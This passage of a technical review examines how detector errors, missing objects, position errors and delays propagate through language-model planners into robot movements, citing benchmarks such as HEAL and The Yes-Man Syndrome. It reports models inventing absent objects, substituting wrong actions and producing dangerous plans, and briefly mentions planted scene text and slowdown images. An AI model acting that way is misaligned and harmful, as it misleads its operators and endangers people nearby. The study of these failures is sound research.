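A robot that has to lift a mug by its handle may send the detector the query "handle". The answer is useful only if it depends on whether the handle is there. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 452 pairs of pictures, each a real photograph and a copy with one essential part removed, such as the spout of a kettle or the handlebar of a bicycle. OWLv2 (the successor to OWL-ViT), YOLOE and Grounding DINO searched every picture for the part by name, and the researchers recorded the highest score from each search.

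They summarised the scores as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen original scores higher than a randomly chosen edited picture, with ties counting as half. If two originals score 0.9 and 0.6 and two edited pictures score 0.7 and 0.3, the original scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. The AUROC compares scores directly, so it does not depend on the choice of threshold.

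| Detector | AUROC | Reports the part when it is there | Reports the part after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 0.635 | 85.8% | 74.1% |
| YOLOE | 0.593 | 16.6% | 9.5% |
| Grounding DINO | 0.490 | 90.0% | 89.2% |

The percentages are for each detector's default threshold. Grounding DINO reported the part almost regardless of whether it was there, and YOLOE hardly ever reported it. Changing the threshold would not make any of them reliable. Even at its best threshold, OWLv2 was right only 61.4 percent of the time, averaged over original and edited pictures, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A likely reason is that the rest of the kettle matches "spout" nearly as well as the spout does, because kettles and spouts almost always appear together in training pictures.

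Vision-language models did better but still often failed to notice that the part was missing. In October 2026 Luo and colleagues asked nine of them whether the part was visible. The models recognised its absence in 40 to 70 percent of the edited pictures, compared with 98 percent for human annotators. The researchers then added a simulated report that a detector had failed to find the part. The average recognition rate rose from 51 to 58 percent when the report came before the question, and to 66 percent when it came after the model's first answer with a request to reconsider. Even with the later report, each model left between 44 and 85 percent of its initial errors uncorrected.

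The simulated report was also always correct. OWLv2 and Grounding DINO would have reported the part as present in most of these pictures and so supported the model's mistake.

### Asking for an object that is not there

*VIRO* (2026) points out that methods for locating a described object usually assume the object is in the image, but it is absent from most images a robot takes while searching a building. Software that picks the highest-scoring box always returns one, even when the object is absent. A confidence threshold prevents this only if the best wrong match scores below it.

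A vision-language model choosing among the detector's boxes often still picks one when the described object is absent. In one test in *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026), 30 percent of the descriptions referred to something absent. Qwen2.5-VL correctly declined to choose in 17.4 percent of those cases and the newer Qwen3-VL in 65.5 percent. When the picture contained something of the same category as the absent object, the figures dropped to 8.7 and 50.6 percent. Relying on a yes-or-no answer about whether the object was present raised overall accuracy from 65.8 to 84.1 percent for Qwen2.5-VL and from 81.9 to 86.0 percent for Qwen3-VL.

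SAM 3 has a similar division built in. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, argue that deciding whether an object is present requires a view of the whole image, while drawing its outline requires attention to one place. The model therefore works in these steps:

1. It encodes the image and a short noun phrase, and mixes the two.
2. One part of the network estimates the probability that the phrase applies to anything in the image. This is the presence score.
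3. For each candidate region, another part estimates how likely the region is to match, assuming that a matching object exists somewhere.
4. The model multiplies the region's match score by the presence score and keeps the region if the result is at least 0.5.

Take the query "mug" in the kitchen, with invented scores:

| Scene | Region | Presence score | Match score | Final score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
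| Mugs on the table | right-hand mug | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | yes |
| Mugs on the table | bowl | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 | no |
| Mugs already cleared | bowl | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | no |

Once the mugs have gone, the bowl's match score can rise to 0.80, because the bowl is the best candidate assuming there is a mug. The low presence score corrects for that assumption. If the model had wrongly set the presence score at 0.70, the bowl would have scored 0.56 and been reported to the robot as a mug. The model can just as easily set the presence score too low. Because a match score cannot exceed 1, any presence score below 0.5 removes every region, however well it matches. This gives a system that watches for hands another way to miss one.

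Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on their own benchmark, which includes many phrases for absent objects. SAM 3 scored 54.1 on a combined measure of recognition and outlining, compared with 24.6 for the best earlier model and 72.8 for people. Adding the presence score raised the combined score by only 1.5 points. It also improved the model's yes-or-no decisions about presence from 0.77 to 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate experiment, the same measure rose from 0.44 to 0.68 when the model was trained on "hard negatives", which are phrases for absent things that it is likely to confuse with something in the picture. The training examples therefore appear to matter more than the presence score.

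Detectors still accept wrong names for misleading objects. For *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited 2,146 pictures to make a wrong name plausible. They gave a suitcase a giraffe's pattern, put a teddy bear in the snow and turned an aeroplane into a cloud of the same shape. SAM 3 accepted the wrong name in 21.2 percent of cases, YOLO-World in 47.6 percent, and a combination of Grounding DINO with an earlier SAM model in 94.5 percent.

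SAM 3 usually rejected "giraffe" for the suitcase and "polar bear" for the teddy bear, with error rates of about 10 and 8 percent for those two kinds of edit. When the edit changed the material, SAM 3 accepted the wrong name 66.3 percent of the time. Having GPT-5.5 check SAM 3's results cut that rate to 29.2 percent but raised the rate of errors caused by misleading surroundings from 7.9 to 12.0 percent.

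SAM 3 also rejects objects that it has located. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, ran it on photographs of transparent objects. It returned a detection for "glass" in 93 percent of them and for "see-through object" in 1 percent. Yet an internal map, read before the presence score is applied, outlined the objects almost equally well for both phrases, with an IoU of 0.88 for "glass" and 0.84 for "see-through object", so the presence score had blocked the detections. Fixing the score at 1 restores many of them, but the score can then no longer indicate that nothing matches the phrase. The updated SAM 3.1 behaves almost identically. If a planner sends "see-through object" instead of "glass", the robot may detect nothing on a table that has a glass on it.

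### Trying different words

Other detectors are sensitive to wording too. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) reports that replacing "person" with another name for the same target, such as "hiker", changes the results, and that the effect differs between detectors. Adding detail may not help, since *User Prompting Strategies and Prompt Enhancement Methods for Open-Set Object Detection* (2026) found that Grounding DINO performed worse with long lists of visual properties than with shorter queries.

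A robot can instead check the detector's response and reword the query if needed. *Failure-Aware Query Refinement for Reliable Open-Vocabulary Home-Robot Perception* (2026) describes a system that does this without changing the detector. It first classifies the response as GOOD (no repair needed), MISS (target not found), WEAK (target detected weakly), or NOISY (response to distracting objects). A separate program for each kind of failure proposes new wordings, and the system reruns the detector to compare them.

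On 9,740 image-target pairs, this raised YOLOE's average precision at an IoU of 0.5 from 0.651 to 0.767. The top-scoring box was correct in 75.0 percent of cases, up from 61.3 percent. That is a large gain for a method that needs no retraining, though the top box was still wrong in a quarter of cases. The biggest gains came in the WEAK and NOISY states, where the detector had already responded to something and better wording could strengthen or redirect the response.

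A MISS is harder to interpret, because the result is empty whether the detector failed to find the mug or the mug is gone. If the mug is gone, each new wording gives the detector another chance to mistake the bowl for the mug. A retry loop therefore needs a limit and independent evidence that the object is there. Each retry also takes time, so the method is better suited to choosing what to grasp than to monitoring a moving hand.

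Rewording the query cannot produce a usable box where blur or a blind spot has left none. It is also unlikely to make the detectors in Luo and colleagues' test notice a missing spout, because the scores with and without the part overlapped heavily. No wording helps with a property that the camera does not record. A hot mug looks like a cold one apart from a little steam, so the robot needs a thermal camera or a record of which mug somebody has just filled. The query can then simply be "mug".

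## What does the language model do with a wrong list of objects?

With the confidence threshold at 0.70, the planner in the kitchen example might receive the instruction to clear the mugs, along with this object list: "On the table: mug 1 (left), bowl (centre), mug 2 (right)." The person's hand is missing from the list because it scored 0.62.

### What the text leaves out

The list usually omits the detector's confidence scores, so a mug that scored 0.91 looks the same as one that scored 0.71. This loss of information about uncertainty is common in robotics, according to *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026). Mapping software can estimate how likely it is that a moving object exists, but robots largely discard such estimates when they carry out a task. It is still an open question how uncertainty should affect the choice and order of actions.

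The list also omits the runner-up labels. The detector may have scored the right-hand mug 0.80 for "mug" and 0.50 for "bowl", or 0.72 and 0.71, but the planner receives "mug 2" either way. The planner also cannot distinguish an entry for a real object from one produced by text that somebody planted in the scene.

The list loses the most information about objects that are not on it. If it doesn't include a hand, there may be nobody at the table, but it's also possible that the threshold removed the hand, a cereal box hid it, or the query list never included "hand". The planner receives the same text in each case, so it can't tell whether the hand is absent or was missed.

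When the list contains no hand, the chance that the image contains one can depend heavily on the detector's threshold. The invented detector from the earlier threshold table misses 40 of 100 hands at a threshold of 0.70 and 5 of 100 at 0.25. If 20 of every 100 images contain a hand and there are no false detections, the detector misses 8 of the 20 hands at 0.70. The list then shows no hand for 88 images, and 8 of those (9 percent) contain one. At 0.25, the figure is 1 in 81, or about 1 percent. The planner has no information about which figure applies.

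A better list would include the search, for example "looked for hands, found none, right edge of the table hidden". Tankersley and colleagues' simulated robot records visibility, but only for objects that already have an entry. *VLN-NF* (2026), a navigation benchmark, includes instructions that name an object that is not in the specified area. The robot is supposed to answer NOT-FOUND, and the scoring penalises it for giving this answer without having searched properly.

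### From a wrong list to a wrong plan

Given a correct list, a sensible planner would clear mug 1, approach mug 2 from the left to avoid the hand, and leave the bowl alone. The table shows the plan that each kind of error is likely to produce.

| Error | Change to the list | Likely plan | First sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed mug | mug 2 is missing | clear mug 1 and stop | a mug is left on the table |
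| Missed hand | the hand is missing | clear both mugs by the shortest path | none before contact |
| False detection of a mug | mug 3 appears | clear three mugs | the gripper closes on nothing |
| False detection of a hand | a second hand appears | wait or take a detour | the robot avoids an empty spot |
| Bowl labelled "mug" | the bowl becomes mug 3 | clear the bowl as well | the bowl is in the dishwasher |
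| Hand labelled "cloth" | the hand becomes a cloth | clear both mugs, perhaps moving the cloth first | none before contact |
| Misplaced box on mug 2 | none, if the list has only names | the correct plan | the arm goes to the wrong place |

If the detector misses both mugs, the planner has an instruction to clear mugs but none on its list, so it has a reason to stop and ask. If the detector misses only one, the owner will find it on the table afterwards. In either case, somebody can investigate why the task stalled or was left unfinished.

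When the detector misses a hand, the omission doesn't conflict with the instruction, because the instruction never mentioned hands. Every object in the plan is on the list, every step is possible, and the last step completes the task, so software that checks the plan against the list will approve it. Most of the time, the arm may also avoid hitting the hand by luck, and the robot then logs a success. An owner who judges the robot by completed tasks could see hundreds of these successes without learning that the detector overlooks hands.

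A second check doesn't help if it relies on the same wrong information. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical mobile robot whose camera mount has shifted, so an obstacle appears farther from the robot's path than it is. The planner chooses a route that passes too close to the obstacle. As the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, so later images can't correct the mistake. A collision monitor that uses the same position estimate may also approve the route.

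Researchers can count these errors in a test because they know where the hazards are. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), for example, records a "hazard miss" whenever a model reports no hazard in a hazardous scene. A robot in somebody's kitchen has no list of the actual hazards to check its output against.

### When a needed object is missing

Language models often keep planning when an object the task requires is not on the list, which makes a missed target harder to notice. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models with 2,574 prompts. Each prompt contained a household task and a text list of the objects in the scene, with their current and possible states. The model had to answer with a set of goals, such as "washing machine: on" or "soap: inside washing machine", for other software to turn into actions.

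The tasks came from two simulated environments. Those in VirtualHome leave much unsaid (writing an email, for example, means turning on a computer first), while those in BEHAVIOR mostly spell out which object goes where. The researchers took prompts from an existing benchmark and changed the task or the scene in one of four ways:

- They added an absent object to the task, for example by telling the robot not to bump into a printer (438 prompts).
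- They deleted an object that the task needed from the list (1,260 prompts).
- They replaced the names on the list with synonyms, such as "washer" for "washing machine" (438 prompts).
- They replaced the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene, so the task contradicted the scene completely (438 prompts).

The main measure, the object hallucination rate, is the share of objects in the answer that are not on the list. If an answer mentions soap, trousers, a jacket and a washing machine, and only the washing machine is not on the list, the rate is 25 percent. Because the other objects in the answer lower this rate, the researchers also measured how often a deleted object still appeared in the answer. The table gives the VirtualHome results for five of the larger models, in percent.

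| Model | Hallucination rate, original prompts | Needed object deleted | Full contradiction | Deleted object still used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 7.6 | 36.8 | 31.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 16.6 | 14.4 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 22.4 | 36.0 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 22.8 | 37.6 | 46.7 |

When a needed object was deleted from the list, Llama's rate rose from 1.5 to 22.8 percent, and nearly half of its answers still included the deleted object. In BEHAVIOR, where the instructions leave less to infer, the same deletion raised its rate only from 0 to 3.2 percent, though full contradiction raised it to 45.0 percent. Synonyms caused the least trouble overall, but if the list contains a "pail" and the model returns a goal for the "bucket", the next program may not find the object.

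Two small reasoning models noted that the washing machine was not on the list, but inferred one from the task and included it anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse than its predecessor. Turning off its extended reasoning lowered its rate from 22.4 to 14.4 percent after a deletion and from 36.0 to 18.4 percent under contradiction.

Answers without any invented object were often wrong too, because the models substituted something else. One model, told to turn on a washing machine that was not there, turned on the shower. Another model's answer said there was no cat to pick up, then gave picking up some clothes as the goal. Chakraborty and colleagues examined five large models' answers that mentioned no absent object. Only 3 to 20 percent of these were refusals or empty plans after a deletion, compared with 17 to 74 percent under full contradiction. Refusal may not always be right, since a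 robot can still load the laundry when only the soap is missing. But if a robot can't find the mugs and clears the bowl instead, a harmless missed detection has led to a wrong action.

### Newer models

The models in HEAL are now old. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models received 6,069 instructions for photographs from robot datasets. A robot should decline or question every instruction. In 1,250 of them, the requested object is not in the picture.

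The models did best on instructions involving absent objects, but on average they declined only 41.3 percent of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which HEAL also tested, declined 75.2 percent, while Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for robots, declined 31.7 percent. More reasoning again lowered the rate, with GPT-5.4 Mini declining 12.7 percent with no extra reasoning and 4.6 percent at the highest setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may lead a model to construct a workaround instead of declining.

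GPT-5.4's most common failure, with 964 cases, was to pick one of the candidates when the instruction was ambiguous. In another 430 cases it invented a specific target, and in 90 it chose a lookalike, such as a toy apple instead of a real one. Across all six models, only 2.6 percent of instructions with several matching objects led to a refusal or a question. A false detection can create the same ambiguity. If the owner says "bring me the mug" and the list contains a real mug and a printed picture of one, the planner will probably choose one without asking.

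On a sample of 1,000 instructions, prompts that explicitly allowed the models to abstain and gave a few examples raised the abstention rate of Gemini Robotics ER from 18.2 to 93.6 percent and that of GPT-5.4 Mini from 15.4 to 88.6 percent. The test contains no instructions that a robot should carry out, so it is unclear how many ordinary jobs the same prompts would make a robot refuse. The models also saw the photograph, whereas a planner that has only a list can't look for an object that the detector missed.

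### A deleted entry is not quite a miss

HEAL treats a washing machine that it deletes from the list as absent from the room, but a machine that a detector misses is still there. A model that infers from a laundry request that there is a washing machine may therefore be right, although HEAL would count its answer as a hallucination. The robot still can't do the laundry from this inference alone, because the list doesn't give the machine's position. But the model would be wrong to refuse by saying that there is no washing machine.

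When the detector has actually missed an object, the best response is often to look again. Yeke and colleagues count as failures 287 cases in which GPT-5.4 proposed to search for the object and then act, because the model assumed that the search would succeed. Searching is reasonable for a robot with an unreliable detector, as long as the plan also covers the case where the robot finds nothing.

HEAL also deleted objects at random, while real misses have causes. Poor light at one end of the table could hide both a mug and the hand beside it. The planner might then output a question about the missing mug, which would draw a person's attention to that end of the table. Or it might clear the other mug and finish, leaving both errors undetected.

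Most importantly for safety, HEAL's deletion test removed only objects that the task needed. It therefore measured how the language model responds to missed targets, and its results don't show what happens when the list omits a hazard.

### Changing the image instead of the list

An older paper, *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics* (Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), introduced errors earlier in the process by altering the camera images or instructions of two simulated robot systems, VIMA and Instruct2Act. VIMA is a network trained on manipulation tasks, rather than a language model that reads an object list. It takes the instruction and segmented images, in which each object is already outlined, and outputs target positions for the arm. Instruct2Act is closer to a modular robot, because a general language model (GPT-4-Turbo) writes a short program that calls vision and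 movement functions.

The table shows the average success rate over four tasks, in percent, calculated from the results in the March 2025 revision.

| Change to the image | VIMA | Instruct2Act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 27.8 |
| Moved, rotated, cropped or distorted | 31.5 | 11.9 |
| Lower image quality | 79.3 | 10.4 |
| Irrelevant object added | 71.0 | 21.5 |

VIMA's success rate averages 29.9 points below normal across the second and third rows. Wu and colleagues report average drops of 22.2 points for VIMA and 14.6 for Instruct2Act when they also count changes to the instructions. Rotating or cropping the image hurts VIMA most, probably because every object then appears in the wrong place, as it would with misplaced boxes.

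Lower image quality hardly affected VIMA but cut Instruct2Act's success by more than half. A likely reason is that VIMA still received correct outlines from the simulator, while Instruct2Act had to find the objects in the damaged picture. In earlier results from the same project, an invented object in the segmentation lowered VIMA's success by 24.2 points, while one that appeared only in the colour image lowered it by 4.7. The false entry in the segmentation did more harm because VIMA depended more on the processed description of the scene than on the picture.

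### Would a better planner notice?

Planners have improved a great deal since these tests. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current models on 157 planning tasks in October. OpenAI's Astra completed 80.3 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 70.1 percent. Such models will probably catch more bad input than Llama-3.3 did, at least when something in the input looks wrong. A good planner could flag a list with three mugs when the owner mentioned two, or a "cloth" that moves between frames without anyone touching it.

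When the detector misses a hazard, the list may contain no sign of the error. If it overlooks a person's hand at a table, it may return the same list it would return for a table with nobody there. The planner then has the same input in both situations and no basis for treating them differently, however capable it is.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a safe plan depends on a single entry in the object list. A robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. Leaving the knife on the table would complete the task but is dangerous, so the robot should put it in a drawer. If the description omits the child, leaving the knife on the table appears safe.

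One benchmark tested 23 language models as planners on 1,044 difficult tasks. The description given to the models always contained the information needed to infer the danger, but many still overlooked it. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4 percent of the tasks but produced a dangerous plan for about 28 percent. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, was the safest, yet nearly one in five of its workable plans was dangerous.

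Larger models were much better at planning but not much better at avoiding danger. Among 18 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 percent, while the share that avoided danger, workable or not, ranged only from 38 to 57 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of plans that were both workable and safe was close to the product of the two:

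safe and workable ≈ workable × avoids danger.

For Llama-3.1-405B, this gives 0.525 × 0.520, or about 27 percent. Larger models were safer mostly because they produced more workable plans.

The detector's misses add to the planner's mistakes. Suppose the detector finds 80 of 100 hands, as in the earlier example at a threshold of 0.45, and the planner properly accounts for 81 percent of the hazards on its list, roughly GPT-5's figure. The robot then deliberately avoids about 65 of the 100 hands. A perfect planner would raise this to 80, and only a better detector or some other source of information could raise it further. The real numbers would depend on the task, and some plans would avoid a hand by luck.

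If the planner gets the image as well as the list, it has another chance to spot the hand, but it may still make an unsafe plan after seeing a hazard. In *SafetyALFRED* (2026), the most common error was ignoring a hazard during a task, even though the model correctly identified it when asked about the same scene. The next most common error was failing to see the hazard at all.

A planner can also allow for missed objects without detecting the errors. It could assume somebody may be sitting at the table whenever a chair is pulled out, keep the arm away from the table's edge, and move slowly near full mugs. These precautions work even when the list is wrong, but they slow down every job at an empty table.

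## How do position errors and delays become wrong movements?

Suppose the planner correctly decides to pick up mug 2 from the left. The plan contains no coordinates, so the motion software has to calculate the mug's position from its bounding box, the depth image and the direction of the camera. An error in any of these moves the gripper's target. The target can also go out of date, because the mug or the hand can move after the camera takes its picture.

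### From a pixel to a point in the room

Back-projection treats a pixel as a direction and uses the measured depth to find how far along that direction the object lies:

P = d K⁻¹ (u, v, 1)

Here u and v are the pixel's horizontal and vertical positions in the image, and d is the depth at that pixel, measured along the camera's central axis. The extra 1 lets a matrix act on the pixel. P is the resulting point in camera coordinates, with x to the right, y downwards and z straight ahead.

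K is the camera's intrinsic matrix. Its rows are (f, 0, u₀), (0, f, v₀) and (0, 0, 1), where f is the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the pixel straight ahead of the camera, usually near the middle of the image. K converts a point in space into a pixel, and its inverse, K⁻¹, reverses the conversion. Multiplying everything out gives

x = d (u − u₀) / f,  y = d (v − v₀) / f,  z = d.

In the kitchen image, the centre of the box around the right-hand mug is at pixel (450, 260). If the focal length is 600 pixels, the image centre is (320, 240) and the depth (the mug's distance ahead of the camera) is 0.8 m, then the mug is 0.8 × 130 ÷ 600 = 0.173 m to the right of the camera's axis and 0.8 × 20 ÷ 600 = 0.027 m below it.

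The arm needs this position relative to its own base, which takes one more equation:

P(robot) = R P + t

The rotation matrix R gives the camera's orientation relative to the base, and t gives its position. Engineers measure both when they calibrate the robot. If the camera is mounted on a moving robot and the software uses room coordinates, R and t change constantly, and any error in the robot's estimate of its own position carries over to the estimated position of every object.

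### What a small error does to the target

At a depth of 0.8 m and a focal length of 600 pixels, a 10-pixel error in the centre of the box moves the target by 0.8 × 10 ÷ 600 = 0.013 m, or 13 mm. The gap between the mug's box and the hand's box is 5 pixels, which is less than 7 mm at the same depth. The error barely affects a benchmark score, but it is about twice as wide as the gap between the mug and the hand.

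The error is much larger if the centre of the box falls on the background. This can happen with a ring-shaped object or a hand with spread fingers, and depth cameras often measure the surface behind a drinking glass. If the depth reading comes from a background 1.2 m away, the target is 0.4 m too deep and, because x also depends on depth, 87 mm too far to the right. An arm moving to that point may knock the mug over or hit the hand.

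If a camera has turned by 3 degrees since its calibration, the calculated position of a target 0.8 m away shifts by 0.8 m × tan 3°, or about 42 mm. The box still fits the mug in the image, so the error can't be detected from the detector's output. Position errors caused by the box and by the camera angle both grow with distance. At 2 m, a 10-pixel box error shifts the position by 33 mm, and a 3-degree camera rotation shifts it by 105 mm.

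Robots can guard against a single bad depth reading by combining many. *MoMa-MO* (Song and Bai, 2026) describes a four-legged robot with an arm. The robot finds objects with YOLOE and filters many depth samples from inside each bounding box. The median, a common filter, works as long as the object fills more than half of the box. But a depth camera measures only the side of an object that faces it. For a mug 80 mm across, even a perfect measurement gives a point 40 mm in front of the mug's middle, so the software has to add 40 mm to the depth.

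### An apple, an oven and a margin of 11.5 millimetres

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how such errors affect a real robot in *Enhancing the LLM-Based Robot Manipulation Through Human-Robot Collaboration*. They connected GPT-4 Turbo to Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has a wheeled base, an arm and a depth camera. YOLOv5 supplied the names and numbers of the objects for GPT-4 Turbo's prompt, and the two equations above converted the box centres into positions. GPT-4 Turbo chose from a library of ready-made movements, such as moving to the apple or closing the gripper, and the system combined the chosen movements with the calculated positions in a short program.

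The library had no movement for some jobs, such as opening an oven door that hinges at the bottom. For these jobs, a person steered the robot with a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller, and the robot stored the motion for later use.

The researchers ran 161 trials in a well-lit kitchen, 23 for each of seven tasks. The program ran in 99.4 percent of the trials. The plan was feasible in 97.5 percent, meaning it would have worked if the robot had located every detected object exactly and moved without error. The robot completed the task in 79.5 percent.

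| Task | Feasible plan | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Put or stack an object | 100% | 91.3% |
| Open the microwave | 100% | 82.6% |
| Open the oven (after a demonstration) | 100% | 91.3% |
| Open a cabinet (after a demonstration) | 100% | 87.0% |
| Clear the table | 95.7% | 87.0% |
| Warm up an apple | 100% | 60.9% |
| Roast an apple (partly demonstrated) | 87.0% | 56.5% |

These percentages correspond to 157 feasible plans and 128 successes, so 29 of the 33 failures occurred even though the plan was feasible. The language model caused the infeasible plans in the roasting task, for example by using the wrong name for a stored motion.

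YOLOv5 sometimes overlooked objects on the table, so the language model received an incomplete list and planned only for the listed objects. The feasibility score counts the resulting plan for clearing the table as infeasible, even though the language model handled its list correctly.

To find out why the two apple tasks failed so often, Liu and colleagues placed a marker at the centre of each object's front surface and compared its position with the one calculated from the box. The apple was 63 mm high and the oven's opening 86 mm, which left a margin of (86 − 63) ÷ 2 = 11.5 mm above and below. The position errors ranged from 9.5 to 12.2 mm. An error of 12.2 mm makes the apple hit the edge of the opening, and one of 9.5 mm leaves only 2 mm for inaccuracy in the arm. Similar errors affected turning the microwave's knob, opening its door fully and stacking cups.

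With the camera in the kitchen example, 11.5 mm corresponds to 8.6 pixels. A box 100 pixels wide and high that is off by this much still has an IoU of 0.84 with the correct box, far above the usual benchmark threshold of 0.5. A box can therefore count as correct in a benchmark and still make the robot fail.

The researchers made these measurements separately from the 161 trials, so it isn't known how many of the 29 failures the detector caused. A slipping gripper or an inaccurate arm could account for some of them. YOLOv5 is also old, and a newer detector might place its boxes better.

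### Errors add up over a long task

Warming up the apple takes four steps: open the microwave, put the apple in, close the door and turn the knob. If each step fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance of completing n steps is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each step has a 5 percent chance of failing, a task succeeds 81 percent of the time with 4 steps, 60 percent with 10 and 36 percent with 20. The 60.9 percent success rate for warming the apple implies a failure rate of about 12 percent per step, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' remark that every sub-task succeeded more than 80 percent of the time.

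The formula fits the table-clearing task less well. If each of three objects had the 91.3 percent success rate of the put-or-stack task, the robot would clear the table 76 percent of the time, but it succeeded in 87 percent of trials. With only 23 trials, the difference could be due to chance. A storage place may also tolerate larger position errors than a stack of cups does, in which case the steps don't share the same p.

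Failures are not independent when they have a common cause. Suppose the camera mount has slipped in 5 percent of jobs, and every step fails in those jobs. The robot then completes 95 percent of its jobs, whether they have 4 steps or 20, so the formula, which assumes independent failures, underestimates the success rate. If failures are independent, one retry per step lowers the failure rate per step from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, and a 10-step task succeeds 98 percent of the time. Retrying does not help when the camera has slipped, because the robot misses by the same 42 mm each time.

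The formula underestimates the risk of failure when one error makes the next more likely. If the robot puts a cup down 12 mm off centre, that cup is a worse base for the next cup stacked on it. If the robot then places the second cup 12 mm off the first in the same direction, the second cup ends up 24 mm from where it should be, although neither error was unusually large.

### How far does a hand move while the robot computes?

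A delay turns into a position error when something moves:

position error = speed × delay.

A hand moving at 1 m per second crosses the 7 mm gap beside the mug in 7 milliseconds. None of the robot computers described below can process an image that quickly.

Small onboard computers run YOLO-World at useful speeds. *Real-time open-vocabulary perception for mobile robots on edge devices* (2025) reports 26 milliseconds per image for the small version and 46 for the extra-large one on a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact Nvidia computer for robots. NanoOWL, a version of OWL-ViT optimised for this hardware, took 9.8 milliseconds. These tests used still photographs and a computer running no other tasks.

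Detection can be much slower on a moving robot. In *Energy-Aware Open-Vocabulary Detection Scheduling for Low-Power Robotic Autonomy*, Basit and Shafique (2026) ran the small YOLO-World on a wheeled robot with the weaker Jetson Orin Nano. The software requested eight detections a second but averaged 4.74, or one every 211 milliseconds. Song and Bai measured 80 milliseconds per detection for YOLOE on their four-legged robot.

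SAM 3 needs more computation. *Detect Anything in Real Time* (Turkcan, 2026) reports that it takes 112 milliseconds for one text query and 336 for three on an RTX 4080, a desktop graphics card. About 78 percent of that time goes into processing the image, which doesn't depend on the query. Turkcan's version processes the image once for all queries and, with some other changes, handles three in 60 milliseconds. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) reports that SAM 3 processes about three images a second on a robot with an older graphics card, a GTX 1080 Ti.

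Language models take longer still. Song and Bai's planner, GPT-5.6 Sol, took 3.05 seconds per call, although it received only text. A robot can avoid the network by running a small model itself, but that isn't necessarily faster. *DynaHMRC* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B took an average of 12.4 seconds to produce a plan on a Jetson AGX Orin and 4.2 seconds on a desktop graphics card.

| Stage | Delay | Hand at 1 m/s moves | Robot at 0.5 m/s moves |
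|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World small, Jetson AGX Orin | 0.026 s | 26 mm | 13 mm |
| YOLOE, four-legged robot | 0.08 s | 80 mm | 40 mm |
| YOLO-World small, moving robot with Orin Nano | 0.21 s | 21 cm | 11 cm |
| SAM 3, three queries, RTX 4080 | 0.34 s | 34 cm | 17 cm |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one plan | 3.05 s | 3 m | 1.5 m |

The delay can be up to twice as long if a hand enters the picture just after an image is taken. If the detector on the Orin Nano is always busy, the next image comes 0.21 seconds later, and its result takes another 0.21 seconds. By then the hand has moved 42 cm, and the arm still needs time to stop. The distance a robot has to keep from people depends on the total delay, including the stopping time, and an attacker may be able to increase that delay with images made to slow the detector down.

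The planner's three-second delay is acceptable for deciding which mug to clear first, but it is too long for avoiding a hand, which can reach the mug and withdraw in that time. A faster part of the robot, one that doesn't wait for the language model, has to stop the movement.

### When speed costs accuracy

A common way to speed up a model is to store its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. This usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but it can break the model. In the Jetson AGX Orin tests, three versions of a model that outlines objects produced outlines with an IoU of 0 after the conversion. One of Turkcan's conversions of SAM 3 cut image processing time from 87 to 26 milliseconds, but its output was almost entirely unlike the correct one (a cosine similarity of 0.058, where 1 is a perfect match). A working conversion took 53 milliseconds. An engineer who measured only speed would have chosen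 the broken version, so the converted model needs its own accuracy test on the robot's computer.

Smaller images also save time. When Turkcan reduced SAM 3's input from 1,008 to 644 pixels across, its speed rose from about 16 to 40 images a second. Average precision fell only from 70.7 to 65.4 for large objects, but from 40.3 to 12.4 for small ones. A robot with this setting would react sooner to a hand close to the camera but miss more of the hands further away.

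A slower method's extra accuracy is useful only if the object stays almost still. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) compares two ways of measuring cucumbers with a depth camera and a Jetson Orin Nano. The faster takes 72 milliseconds and has an error of 8.4 mm, while the slower takes 2.74 seconds and has an error of 6.4 mm. If a robot located objects with the same trade-off, the slower method would be 2 mm more accurate but take about 2.7 seconds longer. An object drifting at 1 mm per second would move 2.7 mm in that extra time, more than cancelling the gain in accuracy.

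How much delay a robot can tolerate depends on the task. Basit and Shafique's robot searched for a stationary bottle or cup and succeeded in 7 of 10 trials at each of three fixed detection rates. Detecting less often only made the search longer, from an average of 93 seconds at the highest rate to 140 seconds at the lowest.

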